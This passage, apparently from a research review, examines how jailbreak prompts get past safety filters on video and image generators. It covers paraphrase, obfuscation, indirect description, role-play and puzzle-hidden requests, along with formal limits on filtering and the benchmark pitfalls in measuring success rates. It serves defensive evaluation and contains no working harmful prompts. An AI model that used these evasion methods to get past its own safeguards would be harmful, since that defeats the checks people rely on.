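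| Filter doesn't recognise it | The jailbreak succeeds | The prompt gets through, but the jailbreak fails |

The bottom right outcome is easy to overlook because a generator still produces a video when it can't interpret the prompt. Lu and colleagues point out that image models given a random string tend to return a coherent picture rather than noise. A polished clip therefore doesn't show that the generator interpreted the prompt correctly. This is why the bypass rate, which counts every prompt that gets through, can be much higher than the attack success rate, which counts only those that also produce banned content.

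Paraphrase mainly exploits a difference in vocabulary between the generator and the filter. Given "a vermilion aerostat", a generator that has learned both words produces a red balloon, but a smaller filter may not connect the phrase with one. If neither system has learned the words, the prompt gets through but produces something else.

With indirect description, the generator has to infer the object that the prompt doesn't name. A weak generator might draw a floating tomato where a better one would draw a balloon. Upgrading the video model can therefore make a filter less effective even if the filter stays the same, and tests of the filter on the old model would not reveal this.

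To catch obfuscated prompts, a filter needs to respond to the same features as the generator, but it doesn't need to be more capable overall. A large language model may find only gibberish in a nonsense string that matches "red balloon" in the generator's text encoder, even if the model is far better at English than the encoder. A filter that uses the encoder's output receives that matching vector. Liu and colleagues built Latent Guard on the image generator's text encoder, which narrows the mismatch between filter and generator. Some mismatch remains because the generator does further processing after encoding the prompt, such as filling in details the prompt left out.

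Ordinary misspellings and translations fail more often because the generator doesn't understand them. If the encoder can't recognize "b-a-l-l-o-o-n" as "balloon", the generator won't draw one. As this argument would predict, Ma and colleagues found a weaker match between text and video for most of their translated prompts. A rewriter that restores the normal spelling helps the user if the only filter comes before it, but a filter placed after the rewriter can catch the restored word.

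### Why role-play needs something that follows instructions

Role-play can work on a chatbot because the model that answers the request also decides whether to refuse it, and a story may change that decision. A diffusion model on its own doesn't decide whether to refuse. The text encoder converts "for a school lesson on helium" into numbers along with the rest of the prompt, and the model generates the video from them. The phrase may add a classroom to the video, but it doesn't affect whether the model generates it.

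Role-play should therefore matter mainly where a language model stands between the user and the generator. A chat front end may decide whether to pass the request on. A rewriter told to remove red balloons may keep one because the user says the lesson requires it. A language-model judge may apply a rule that permits educational material, and then has to assess a claim it can't check. According to Liu and colleagues, the image generator DALL·E 3 combined word lists, language-model preprocessing and image classification. A false purpose might sway the language model in such a system, but it would not change the words on the list or the contents of the finished picture.

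Adding a pretended purpose should therefore help more on a service with a language model in front than on a video model alone. But a long story also changes the vector that a concept filter receives. To rule out that explanation, testers can replace the story with neutral text of the same length. If the neutral version gets through equally often, the effect came from the extra words rather than the pretence. The distinction is harder to draw in a system where one model both follows instructions and generates the video.

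### Risk that develops over time

The test for stretches of video that Zou and colleagues proposed, S_dyn, has a counterpart for single frames, S_stat. For a video *V* with frames *v*₁ to *v*_T, they use the two tests to define two kinds of risk:

R_stat(*V*) = max over *t* of S_stat(*v*ₜ)

R_dyn(*V*) = max over *t*₁ ≤ *t*₂ of S_dyn(*v*ₜ₁:ₜ₂)

The video is unsafe if R_stat or R_dyn equals 1. A single frame containing a red balloon makes R_stat equal 1. The clip with the scrap of rubber, the puffed cheeks and the taut string has R_stat = 0 and R_dyn = 1.

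Static risk is therefore visible in a single frame, while dynamic risk may be visible only across a sequence of frames. Temporally emergent risk also requires a prompt that looks harmless, like the one about the argument in the car park.

A check based only on the prompt's literal words cannot detect this kind of risk, because the risk depends on how the model continues the scene, which the prompt doesn't specify. Suppose two users send the same prompt about a clown who starts to blow into a piece of red rubber. The service starts each clip from different random noise, and the balloon fills in one clip but slips from his lips in the other. The check must allow both requests or block both, so it is wrong about one of the clips.

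A safeguard can still estimate the risk by predicting what usually happens next. Zou and colleagues' defence does this by sketching a beginning, middle and end before the video is generated. The prediction goes beyond the words in the prompt, and it can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Image generators also supply things that the user left out. DALL·E 3, for example, drew the Eiffel Tower from a prompt that never named it. Zou and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast between video and still images when they write that all of an image's safety-relevant content must be in the explicit meaning of its prompt.

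### Formal limits on filtering by meaning

Several researchers have tried to prove that filters can't enforce rules about meaning. Most of their results concern language models, and none described here proves that a video service's filter must fail.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) separates syntactic rules, which test whether a text contains a given pattern, from semantic rules, which depend on what the text means. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore reliably judge every program that a language model might write. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and text length. The theorem is also about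 programs, and a video prompt that describes a fairground isn't a program.

Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a language model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, such as encryption, and the user may know how to reverse it. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some transformation turns the first into the second, so the permitted text might be an encoded version of the forbidden one. A filter that sees only the output can't rule this out, so to be safe it would have to forbid both. The same applies to every other text, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

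The proof assumes that the model carries out the transformation accurately. Glukhov and colleagues offer no equivalent proof for input filters, and they say the strict result doesn't cover systems that examine prompts and outputs together. The proof also sets a standard that few services would accept. To meet it, the balloon service would have to ban blue balloons, because a user could recolour one after downloading the clip.

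Amer and colleagues show that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks the rule. If the rule is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A limit on output length changes this, because the number of possible outputs is then finite and a perfect filter exists in principle. The same is true of video. An eight-second clip of 1280 by 720 pixels, at 24 frames per second and 24 bits per pixel, takes up about 4.2 billion bits before compression. There are at most 2 to the power of 4.2 billion such clips, and a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. Nobody could compile that list, so it doesn't help engineers build a practical filter, but its existence in principle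 means that undecidability isn't the reason video filters make mistakes.

Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. A filter could be wrong about infinitely many texts and still be right about nearly everything people ask for. But a low average error is weak evidence that a filter will stop determined users. If one request in 1,000 comes from someone trying to break the rules, and one in 20 of those attempts succeeds, the service will produce a banned clip about once in every 20,000 requests, however well it handles the rest. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about meaning specify a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary, instead of promising that something will never happen.

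*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) contains the formal result closest to the mismatch argument. It proves that, for some specially constructed language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long calculation to solve. The user hides a request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, and disguises the puzzle as ordinary text.

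This result depends on the standard but unproven assumption that such puzzles exist. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but add that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks. A video model that only removes noise isn't designed to solve hidden puzzles, and the proof doesn't show that any existing video model would do so. A language model that rewrites prompts is closer to the systems they studied.

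Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for output filters, including filters that use more computing power than the model itself. In that proof, however, the harm is hidden in the output so that no efficient program can find it. They note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. A red balloon on the screen is easy to recognise, so their theorem does not rule out an output checker that looks for one. The theorem is more relevant to harms that are hard to judge from the clip itself.

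One response to undecidability results is to build systems that are guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. A diffusion model that removes noise in a fixed number of steps already meets this condition. The service can find out what the model will draw for a given prompt and starting noise by running it and inspecting the result. But this takes as much computation as making the video, which a prompt filter is supposed to avoid.

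## How studies decide that a jailbreak succeeded

To measure how often jailbreaks get past a system's safeguards, researchers test it with a set of jailbreak prompts and report the share that succeeded. Two teams can get very different figures from the same system, depending on what they count as success, who judges the output, which requests they test and how many tries they allow.

### The conditions for success

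Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for image generators that they designed to extend to video, give a strict definition. A jailbreak prompt succeeds only if it meets four conditions:

1. The prompt passes the prompt checker.
2. The output passes the output checker.
3. A judge finds that the output is harmful.
4. The output matches the original banned request.

The judge is a person or model, separate from the service, that the researchers use afterwards to find out whether the safeguards made a mistake. If the same classifier served as both output checker and judge, no output could meet both the second and third conditions, and every attack would fail by definition.

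Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester sends the balloon service 100 disguised versions of "A red balloon drifts over a fairground."

| Conditions applied | Prompts that count as successes |
|---|---|
| First only | 70 |
| First and second | 60 |
| First, second and third | 20 |
| All four | 12 |

The output checker blocks 10 of the 70 generated clips, and the service delivers the other 60. Of those, 40 show kites, tomatoes or empty skies, eight show a red balloon in the wrong place, such as a kitchen, and 12 show the requested scene. From the same 100 prompts, the tester could report a success rate of 70% by counting every generated clip, or 12% by counting only the delivered clips that show the requested scene.

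The two main measures follow from these conditions. For *N* prompts, let *a*ᵢ be 1 if prompt *i* and its output pass every check, and let *h*ᵢ be 1 if the judge finds banned content. Each is 0 otherwise.

Bypass rate = (1/*N*) Σ *a*ᵢ

Attack success rate = (1/*N*) Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

In the example, these are 60% and 20%. Jin and colleagues found a difference just as large for two of the attack methods they tested, which had bypass rates of about 50% to 58% but attack success rates of about 2% to 8%.

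Chatbot research shows the same effect. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. One chatbot had often just translated the request back into English.

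The attack success rate that Jin and colleagues report leaves out their fourth condition, which they measure separately. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the test. It doesn't matter to the balloon service, because a red balloon breaks its rules whether it appears in a kitchen or over a fairground. But a researcher studying whether a paraphrase preserves a request needs the fourth condition. Without it, a prompt that lost its original meaning but produced some other banned content would count as a success.

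Studies also need to include refused requests when they calculate a success rate. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) sent 11,024 harmful requests to the commercial service Seedance 2.0. Each request combined at least two of text, pictures, sound and video. The service produced 7,220 clips, of which 3,750 showed the intended harm. The researchers counted refusals as failed attacks and reported a success rate of 34.0%. Leaving refusals out would have raised it to 51.9%.

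The success rate also depends on how strict the tester makes the checker. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test system from open video models and an openly available image checker. They set the checker to block about 5% of harmless clips, but had only 30 such clips for calibration. Resampling those 30 clips moved the blocking threshold so much that the success rate for one group of prompts ranged from 27% to 62%.

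### How reliable the judges are

For T2VSafetyBench, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. They showed it one frame per second of video, along with the original prompt and a definition of the unsafe content, and asked for a score from 0% to 100%. They counted a video as unsafe if it scored above 50%. They also recruited 60 volunteers to watch the full videos, and at least three of them rated each one.

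In the earlier version of the benchmark, which had 12 categories, the correlation between GPT-4's judgments and the volunteers' was above 0.8 in most categories and highest for temporal risk, at 0.89. It was only 0.71 for political sensitivity, 0.68 for illegal activities and 0.60 for disturbing content. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not fully understand what frightens people when there is no explicit gore.

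Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so an automated judge can correlate well with human ratings and still be consistently too lenient. For disturbing content from one model, GPT-4 marked 73.4% of the videos as unsafe, while human volunteers marked 97.8%.

The high correlation for temporal risk is surprising because three of the four models made clips of only three or four seconds, so GPT-4 had very few frames to compare. One model produced nearly all the unsafe clips in this category. If the correlation pools all four models, GPT-4 could have achieved it mostly by distinguishing that model's clips from the others'.

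Miao and colleagues argued that one frame per second was enough because models at the time produced only gradual, subtle changes. That argument is weaker for newer systems that cut between several shots. Ma and colleagues also used a GPT model, GPT-4o, to judge their videos, citing earlier research that found its judgments agreed with people's.

### What sampled frames miss

A judge that is given only sampled frames can miss a brief violation that falls between them, or harm that appears only across the sequence. Output checkers that sample frames have the same two weaknesses.

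Cao and colleagues tested an output checker that inspected eight of each clip's 97 frames. It passed 107 clips that an AI judge, viewing eight frames in order, rated as harmful. When they ran the checker on all 97 frames, it caught 35 of these clips but passed every frame of the other 72.

Then 110 people rated 61 clips that the checker had passed and the AI judge had classified as harmful, mixed with 64 harmless ones. Each person saw the material in only one form. A rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

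| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in the correct order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Video played backwards | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

People recognised much less harm when the same frames appeared in the wrong order. Even with eight stills, recognition was about 11 percentage points lower than with the video. The figure for a single frame is low partly because Cao and colleagues chose clips that had already passed a frame-by-frame checker. They also chose only clips that the AI judge had flagged, so the study can't show how many harmful clips the judge missed.

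Newer AI judges still disagree with people and with each other. Jiang and colleagues gave 32,592 generated clips with sound to three AI judges and three human experts. The AI judges were unanimous on 62.29% of the clips and the experts on 96.26%. By majority vote, the AI judges called 49.0% of the clips harmful and the experts 75.6%, even though the experts counted a clip only if it showed the specific harm requested. The AI judges missed harm that came from sound and picture together, and harmful text and symbols within the frames. Jiang and colleagues therefore based their results on the experts' votes.

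The size of the error also varied between video models. The AI majority rated 54.7% of LTX-2's clips and 54.4% of daVinci-MagiHuman's as harmful, so the two models looked almost equally unsafe. The experts rated 91.7% of LTX-2's clips and 78.8% of daVinci-MagiHuman's as harmful.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how this happens. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. For one try per prompt, the expected result is

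Measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of their examples, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to compare two services or two types of jailbreak prompt. Researchers need to check the judge against human judgments separately for each service or prompt type.

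### Whether the prompts ask for banned content

A test can also go wrong if its prompts are mislabeled. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used set of about 4,700 prompts for testing image generators, and found that 36.3% of the prompts were safe or irrelevant to image safety. Another 35.1% concerned copyright, a category the original labels did not include.

If those new labels are right, a perfect filter would let through 36.3% of I2P, and a study that treated the whole set as harmful would report that share as a bypass rate. The same prompts would lower the attack success rate, because they would mostly produce harmless pictures. Only 28.6% of the set would be relevant to a service with no copyright rule.

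The new labels may have errors too. Labels based on wording alone are least reliable when a prompt describes something indirectly. For example, someone could reasonably mark the earlier prompt about the clown and the piece of red rubber as safe.

Chouldechova and colleagues found similar problems in a set of 160 supposedly harmful chatbot prompts. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the 10 prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

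### The rate for plain requests

A success rate for disguised prompts is weak evidence about the effect of the disguise unless the study also reports the rate for the same requests in plain form. Suppose 40% of paraphrased requests for a red balloon produce one. Paraphrasing helped if the plain request works 5% of the time, but it lowered the success rate if the plain request works 60% of the time.

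Cao and colleagues had a language model paraphrase prompts from T2VSafetyBench's sequential action category. At least one of four tries produced a harmful clip that passed the checks for 28.8% of the paraphrased prompts, compared with 32.7% of the originals. The 28.8% success rate is therefore not evidence that paraphrasing helped. But the originals were already euphemistic, and a keyword filter blocked only 4% of the prompts in the full test, so the comparison doesn't show whether paraphrasing openly worded requests would help.

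The effect of disguising a request can also differ between systems. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, direct requests succeeded 96.2% of the time on LTX-2, compared with 83.5% for requests in their jailbreak category. On Seedance 2.0, which has commercial safeguards, direct requests succeeded 31.2% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the jailbreak category. A disguised request may lose some of the banned content, which makes it less likely to succeed on any system, while the disguise helps only where there are safeguards to get past. However, the direct and disguised requests came from different pools, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the disguise.

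A service that refuses a request once may comply on a later try, so testers who start with requests it has already refused can't assume that the success rate without a disguise is zero. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the chatbot Llama 2, and their AI judge found no successes on the first try. When they sent each request 100 times without changing a word, the judge found at least one success for half of them. A tester who added a disguise between tries could easily have credited the disguise with those successes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving plain requests the same number of tries as disguised ones, and reporting their single-try rate as well.

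### Repeated tries

Because the starting noise varies, a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. Many studies therefore count a prompt as successful if any of several tries works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Mustafa and colleagues tested artistic framing on the image generator Stable Diffusion and reported a 27.65% success rate for one try. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in four would be 1 − 0.7235⁴, or 72.6%, but they measured 50.25%. Both reported rates are averages over three safety checkers, and they don't quite match the paper's separate figures for each checker, which average 29.8% for one try and 53.6% for four. Using those averages, the predicted rate for four tries is 75.7%, still higher than the measured 53.6%.

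The likely explanation is that successes cluster in certain prompts. Suppose half the prompts succeed 55.3% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate for one try is 27.65%, but only 48.0% of prompts succeed at least once in four tries, because more tries don't help the half that never succeed. If 27.65% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, four tries would give the same result as one.

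The pattern is similar for video. For the unaltered sequential action prompts, Cao and colleagues measured a success rate of 12.5% with one try and 32.7% when any of four tries could succeed. If the tries were independent, the second rate would be 41.4%. Some prompts therefore succeed much more often than the average suggests, and a safeguard team can learn more from the results for each prompt than from the overall rate.

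The single-try rate estimates how often one generation goes wrong, while the any-of-four rate is closer to what a persistent user could achieve. A study that compares one method's single-try rate with another's any-of-four rate can mistake extra tries for a better method. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a chatbot study that gave one method 392 tries per request and a rival method a single final answer, then concluded that the first was more effective. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

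They also resampled plain requests 50 times on one version of Llama 2, using a setting that makes its answers unusually varied, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. The 83% should also be treated with caution because it came from the set of 160 prompts that included the question about dating apps.

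Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless clips, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of four harmless clips 18.5% of the time.

Choosing prompts by their results can also inflate the measured success rate. Cao and colleagues ran an automated search for effective prompts and first scored the selected prompts on the same random starting noise used to select them. The success rate was 46.7%. In their main test, which used fresh noise and more requests, it was 7.5% per try. The original prompts succeeded on 5.3% of tries, and the difference was not statistically significant.

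## Controlled tests of filters on image generators

JailbreakDiffBench, which Jin and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, tests prompt filters, image checkers and complete systems on shared sets of prompts and pictures. It covers only still images, so its results apply only partly to video.

Prompt filters carry over to video better than image checkers do, because they work before anything is generated. A video gives an image checker more frames in which to spot harmful content, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags 2.9% of harmless pictures, and its errors on eight frames are independent, it will flag at least one frame in 21% of harmless clips. The real figure would be lower, because frames from the same clip look alike. The checker would still miss harm that appears only across a sequence of frames.

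The same starting picture can also lead to very different videos, depending on the prompt. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a picture of hands next to a knife can become a cooking clip or a scene of self-harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest testing video models directly with the prompts from *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, their benchmark for image generators. Those prompts would mainly test for harm visible in a single frame.

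### Prompt filters

Jin and colleagues gave 12 prompt filters three kinds of prompt:

- 10,000 harmless prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection written by real users of Stable Diffusion.
- 3,750 harmful prompts in nine categories, from earlier test sets and from sites such as 4chan, Discord and Reddit.
- 2,000 adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a program that searches for wordings that get past safeguards.

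Five people labelled each prompt independently and went with the majority, discussing any case that had none.

The published catch rates combine the harmful and adversarial prompts. The rate for the harmful prompts alone is the average of the results for each category, weighted by its number of prompts.

| Filter | Harmful and adversarial prompts caught | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
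|---|---|---|---|
| Word matcher | 15.6% | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 43.8% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| Google's moderation tool | 75.9% | 73.7% | 9.6% |
| BERT classifier | 83.5% | 76.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 79.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 76.6% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 89.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 86.7% | 84.2% | 28.7% |

The word matcher is a keyword filter that took one millisecond per prompt. The BERT classifier, a small language model trained to recognise unsafe text, took about 18 milliseconds. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini acted as language-model judges, following written rules that also included sample prompts in the versions "with examples".

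Catch rates varied widely between categories. The word matcher caught 47.4% of prompts about abuse but only 6.3% of those involving disinformation or political figures. OpenAI's tool caught 69.7% of sexual prompts and 5.1% of those that infringed copyright. A filter may score low because its developers built it to enforce different rules, not because it misinterpreted the prompt. GPT-4o caught 88.2% of the copyright prompts, but it had specific instructions to look for them.

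Llama Guard 3, a model designed for moderation, caught none of the 5,750 harmful and adversarial prompts and blocked none of the harmless ones. But its scores ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 66% of the time, so it had some ability to tell them apart. It may have blocked nothing because of the threshold or the way the test applied the model.

The word matcher's result also depends on its list. Zhang and colleagues built a keyword filter that caught 92.9% of the harmful prompts in their benchmark, but they took the keywords from those same prompts. They had also used a language model to rewrite the prompts to make the harmful meaning clear. Their result shows how well a list can work when the people who write it already know the prompts' wording, but a service has to filter new prompts whose wording it doesn't know in advance.

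### The cost of false alarms

Most people who use a video service aren't trying to break its rules, so even a small false-alarm rate can affect many of them. Suppose the service receives a million prompts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. If the filters perform as they did in JailbreakDiffBench, using the combined catch rates, the results are:

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Share of blocked prompts that are harmful |
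|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matcher | 1,558 | 8,442 | 15,345 | 9.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4,383 | 5,617 | 1,386 | 76.0% |
| BERT classifier | 8,346 | 1,654 | 144,738 | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 7,656 | 2,344 | 66,132 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9,080 | 920 | 542,619 | 1.6% |

Replacing the BERT classifier with GPT-4o would catch 734 more harmful prompts but block almost 398,000 more harmless ones, or about 542 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Few companies would accept this, so a service might not be able to use the filter with the highest catch rate.

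The share in the last column is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the proportion of prompts that are harmful, TPR is the filter's catch rate and FPR is its false-alarm rate. If 10% of prompts were harmful instead of 1%, GPT-4o would be right about 15.5% of the prompts it blocked.

GPT-4o's false-alarm rate is partly due to its instructions. Jin and colleagues told it to reject prompts that included copyrighted artwork or referred to famous people. Taken literally, these rules ban many requests that a service might allow. Adding examples nearly halved the false-alarm rate, while the combined catch rate fell by about four percentage points. The 54.8% false-alarm rate therefore applies to one model with one set of instructions, and may not hold for language-model judges in general.

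Newer filters can do better on ordinary requests. *PGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for systems that accept text and pictures, reports that versions of its filter blocked an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless text queries from real use. At those rates, the service would block roughly 36,500 to 50,000 of its 990,000 harmless prompts. On two test sets designed to measure over-refusal, most versions blocked 13.63% to 15.35% of queries. False-alarm rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the harmless prompts are similar.

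### Nonsense words

JailbreakDiffBench has two sets of adversarial prompts. One keeps the nonsense words that MMA-Diffusion produced, and the other leaves out words that aren't in a dictionary.

| Filter | Caught with nonsense words | Caught without them |
|---|---|---|
| Word matcher | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| BERT classifier | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.5% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 87.5% |

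For GPT-4o, removing the nonsense words raised the share of missed prompts from 0.9% to 12.5%. GPT-4o may have flagged the original prompts partly because the words looked strange. Removing the words may also have removed some of the harmful meaning, in which case GPT-4o was right to pass some of the cleaned prompts. The catch rates can't separate these explanations because they don't measure what an image generator would draw from each version.

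The word matcher and the BERT classifier differ more clearly, because a nonsense word isn't on any list, but a classifier that estimates meaning can still detect the request. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. MMA-Diffusion often got past their keyword filter but did worse than any other method against a text classifier. Methods that used a language model to describe the content indirectly, especially through metaphor, were better at getting past the classifier. A service that tests its filter only with nonsense strings could therefore overestimate how well the filter handles ordinary language.

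### Image checkers

To test image checkers, Jin and colleagues used 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures from ten image generators. People had labelled all of them.

| Image checker | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
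| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure's moderation tool | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o blocked far fewer harmless pictures than harmless prompts, perhaps because it didn't have to predict what the generator would draw. But its instructions for pictures also left out copyright, which gave it fewer reasons to block. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

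Speed also matters, particularly for video. LlavaGuard took about 12.6 seconds per picture, while the Multihead Detector took 0.2 seconds. Checking eight frames one after another with LlavaGuard would take over a minute and a half.

The very low catch rate of OpenAI's moderation tool may not be typical. In this test, the tool's scores separated harmful from harmless pictures no better than chance. But *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used the same tool to label its pictures, because the tool agreed with people more often than the alternatives did. The studies used different pictures and may have used different versions or settings of the tool.

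Zhang and colleagues also found that checking pictures was less effective than checking prompts. Without a filter, 79.0% of their prompts produced a harmful picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in at least one of two tries. Their keyword filter cut this to 11.9% and a text classifier cut it to 17.0%, but two image classifiers cut it only to 51.0% and 66.2%. The keyword filter had an advantage because its list came from the test prompts. The weaker image classifier mainly recognised pornography, reducing the success rate for explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2% but for political figures only from 91.4% to 91.2%. All four filters together cut the overall rate to 8.9%.

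### Getting through and keeping the content

JailbreakDiffBench's tests of complete systems are the best available evidence on how the types of jailbreak prompt differ. Jin and colleagues altered 400 harmful prompts with five published methods. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, the Multihead Detector checked the pictures, and GPT-4o judged whether the pictures that got through were harmful. People then reviewed the pictures that GPT-4o had marked as harmful.

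DACA and PGJ use a language model to describe banned content indirectly. DACA breaks a scene into parts, and PGJ replaces things with others that look similar. SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell use automated searches to replace words or build new strings, so they are forms of obfuscation. The table gives the range of results across seven image generators.

| Method | Type | Passed both checkers | Passed and judged harmful | Also confirmed by people |
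|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | Indirect description | 54.00–58.50% | 4.75–8.25% | 4.25–8.00% |
| PGJ | Indirect description | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6.00% | 1.25–5.50% |
| SneakyPrompt | Obfuscation | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% | 6.25–8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Obfuscation | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% | 4.00–5.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Obfuscation | 0.50–0.75% | 0.50–0.75% | 0–0.50% |

An attack's success rate is its bypass rate multiplied by the share of delivered pictures that are harmful. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early image generator, 228 of DACA's 400 prompts passed both checkers, but only 33 of the resulting pictures were harmful:

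57.0% × 14.5% = 8.25%

SneakyPrompt got only 28 prompts through on the same generator, but all 28 pictures were harmful:

7.0% × 100% = 7.0%

DACA's bypass rate was eight times as high, but DACA produced only five more harmful pictures. With 400 prompts, a difference that small could be due to chance.

These results suggest a trade-off between getting a prompt past the filters and keeping its banned content. If the balloon service's generator responds to "something round, shiny and tomato-coloured" by drawing a tomato, the picture also passes the output checker because it contains no red balloon. Losing the banned content therefore raises the bypass rate. An obfuscated prompt that still produces a red balloon has to pass both checkers, and the output checker has a balloon to detect.

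Ring-A-Bell's prompts got through least often. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the random strings in them, which a language model can easily spot. The benchmark gives only the combined bypass rate for the two checkers, so it doesn't show how many prompts from the other methods each checker stopped.

For all three obfuscation methods, the success rate exactly equals the bypass rate on every generator. All 21 pairs match, which is unlikely to be chance. The searches, or the way the researchers counted their results, may have kept only prompts that had already produced harmful pictures. If so, the table exaggerates how reliably obfuscation preserves harmful content. The human reviewers did confirm that most of the pictures were harmful.

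Harmful pictures didn't always show what the original prompt asked for. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 30% of pictures matched the original request for each of SneakyPrompt and DACA, compared with 58% for MMA-Diffusion. These shares may include pictures that the image checker blocked, but they still suggest that SneakyPrompt often kept some harmful content and lost the requested scene.

People reviewed only the pictures that GPT-4o had marked as harmful, so their review could lower the success rate but not raise it. In the separate test of image checkers, GPT-4o missed 13.6% of harmful pictures. If it missed the same share here, DACA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have produced about 37 harmful pictures, or 9.3% of the prompts, instead of the 32 confirmed. The true figure could be higher, since pictures that have already passed one checker may be harder to judge.

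The benchmark also lacks a success rate for the original prompts, so it can't show how much harmful content the rewording removed. Image generators often fail to produce harmful content even when the request is explicit. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) switched off the external filters on five open image generators and gave them openly harmful prompts. People found the intended harm in 89.2% of the pictures for gore prompts, 47.6% for sexual prompts and 34.5% for self-harm prompts. Some of DACA's harmless pictures may therefore come from prompts that would have failed in their original form.

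These results don't show that more capable generators are better at working out what an indirect description refers to, although they should be. DACA succeeded on 8.25% of prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on 4.75% with the newer FLUX.1-dev. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite trend for unaltered prompts, with success rates of 79.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 92.3% on Stable Diffusion 3. However, they kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which favours those models. Developers may also have removed more harmful material from the training data of some generators than others.

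The low success rates were measured with both checkers running, so they don't show the risk of using an image generator with no safeguards. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reused them as the baseline for "undefended" models. The rates apply to one combination of checkers, and Zou and colleagues measured rates of 20% to 48% on video models to which they had added no defence.

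### Paraphrase and newer checkers

None of the five methods in JailbreakDiffBench is role-play or simple paraphrase. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes a small test of paraphrase with a harmless subject. The researchers trained several models to refuse requests for pictures of feet, then asked for the same thing using a rare expression. All the models refused most prompts that contained the word "feet", but only one ever refused the rare expression. A developer who doesn't know the expression can't test for it. The experiment tested refusals trained into the generator, so a separate filter might do better.

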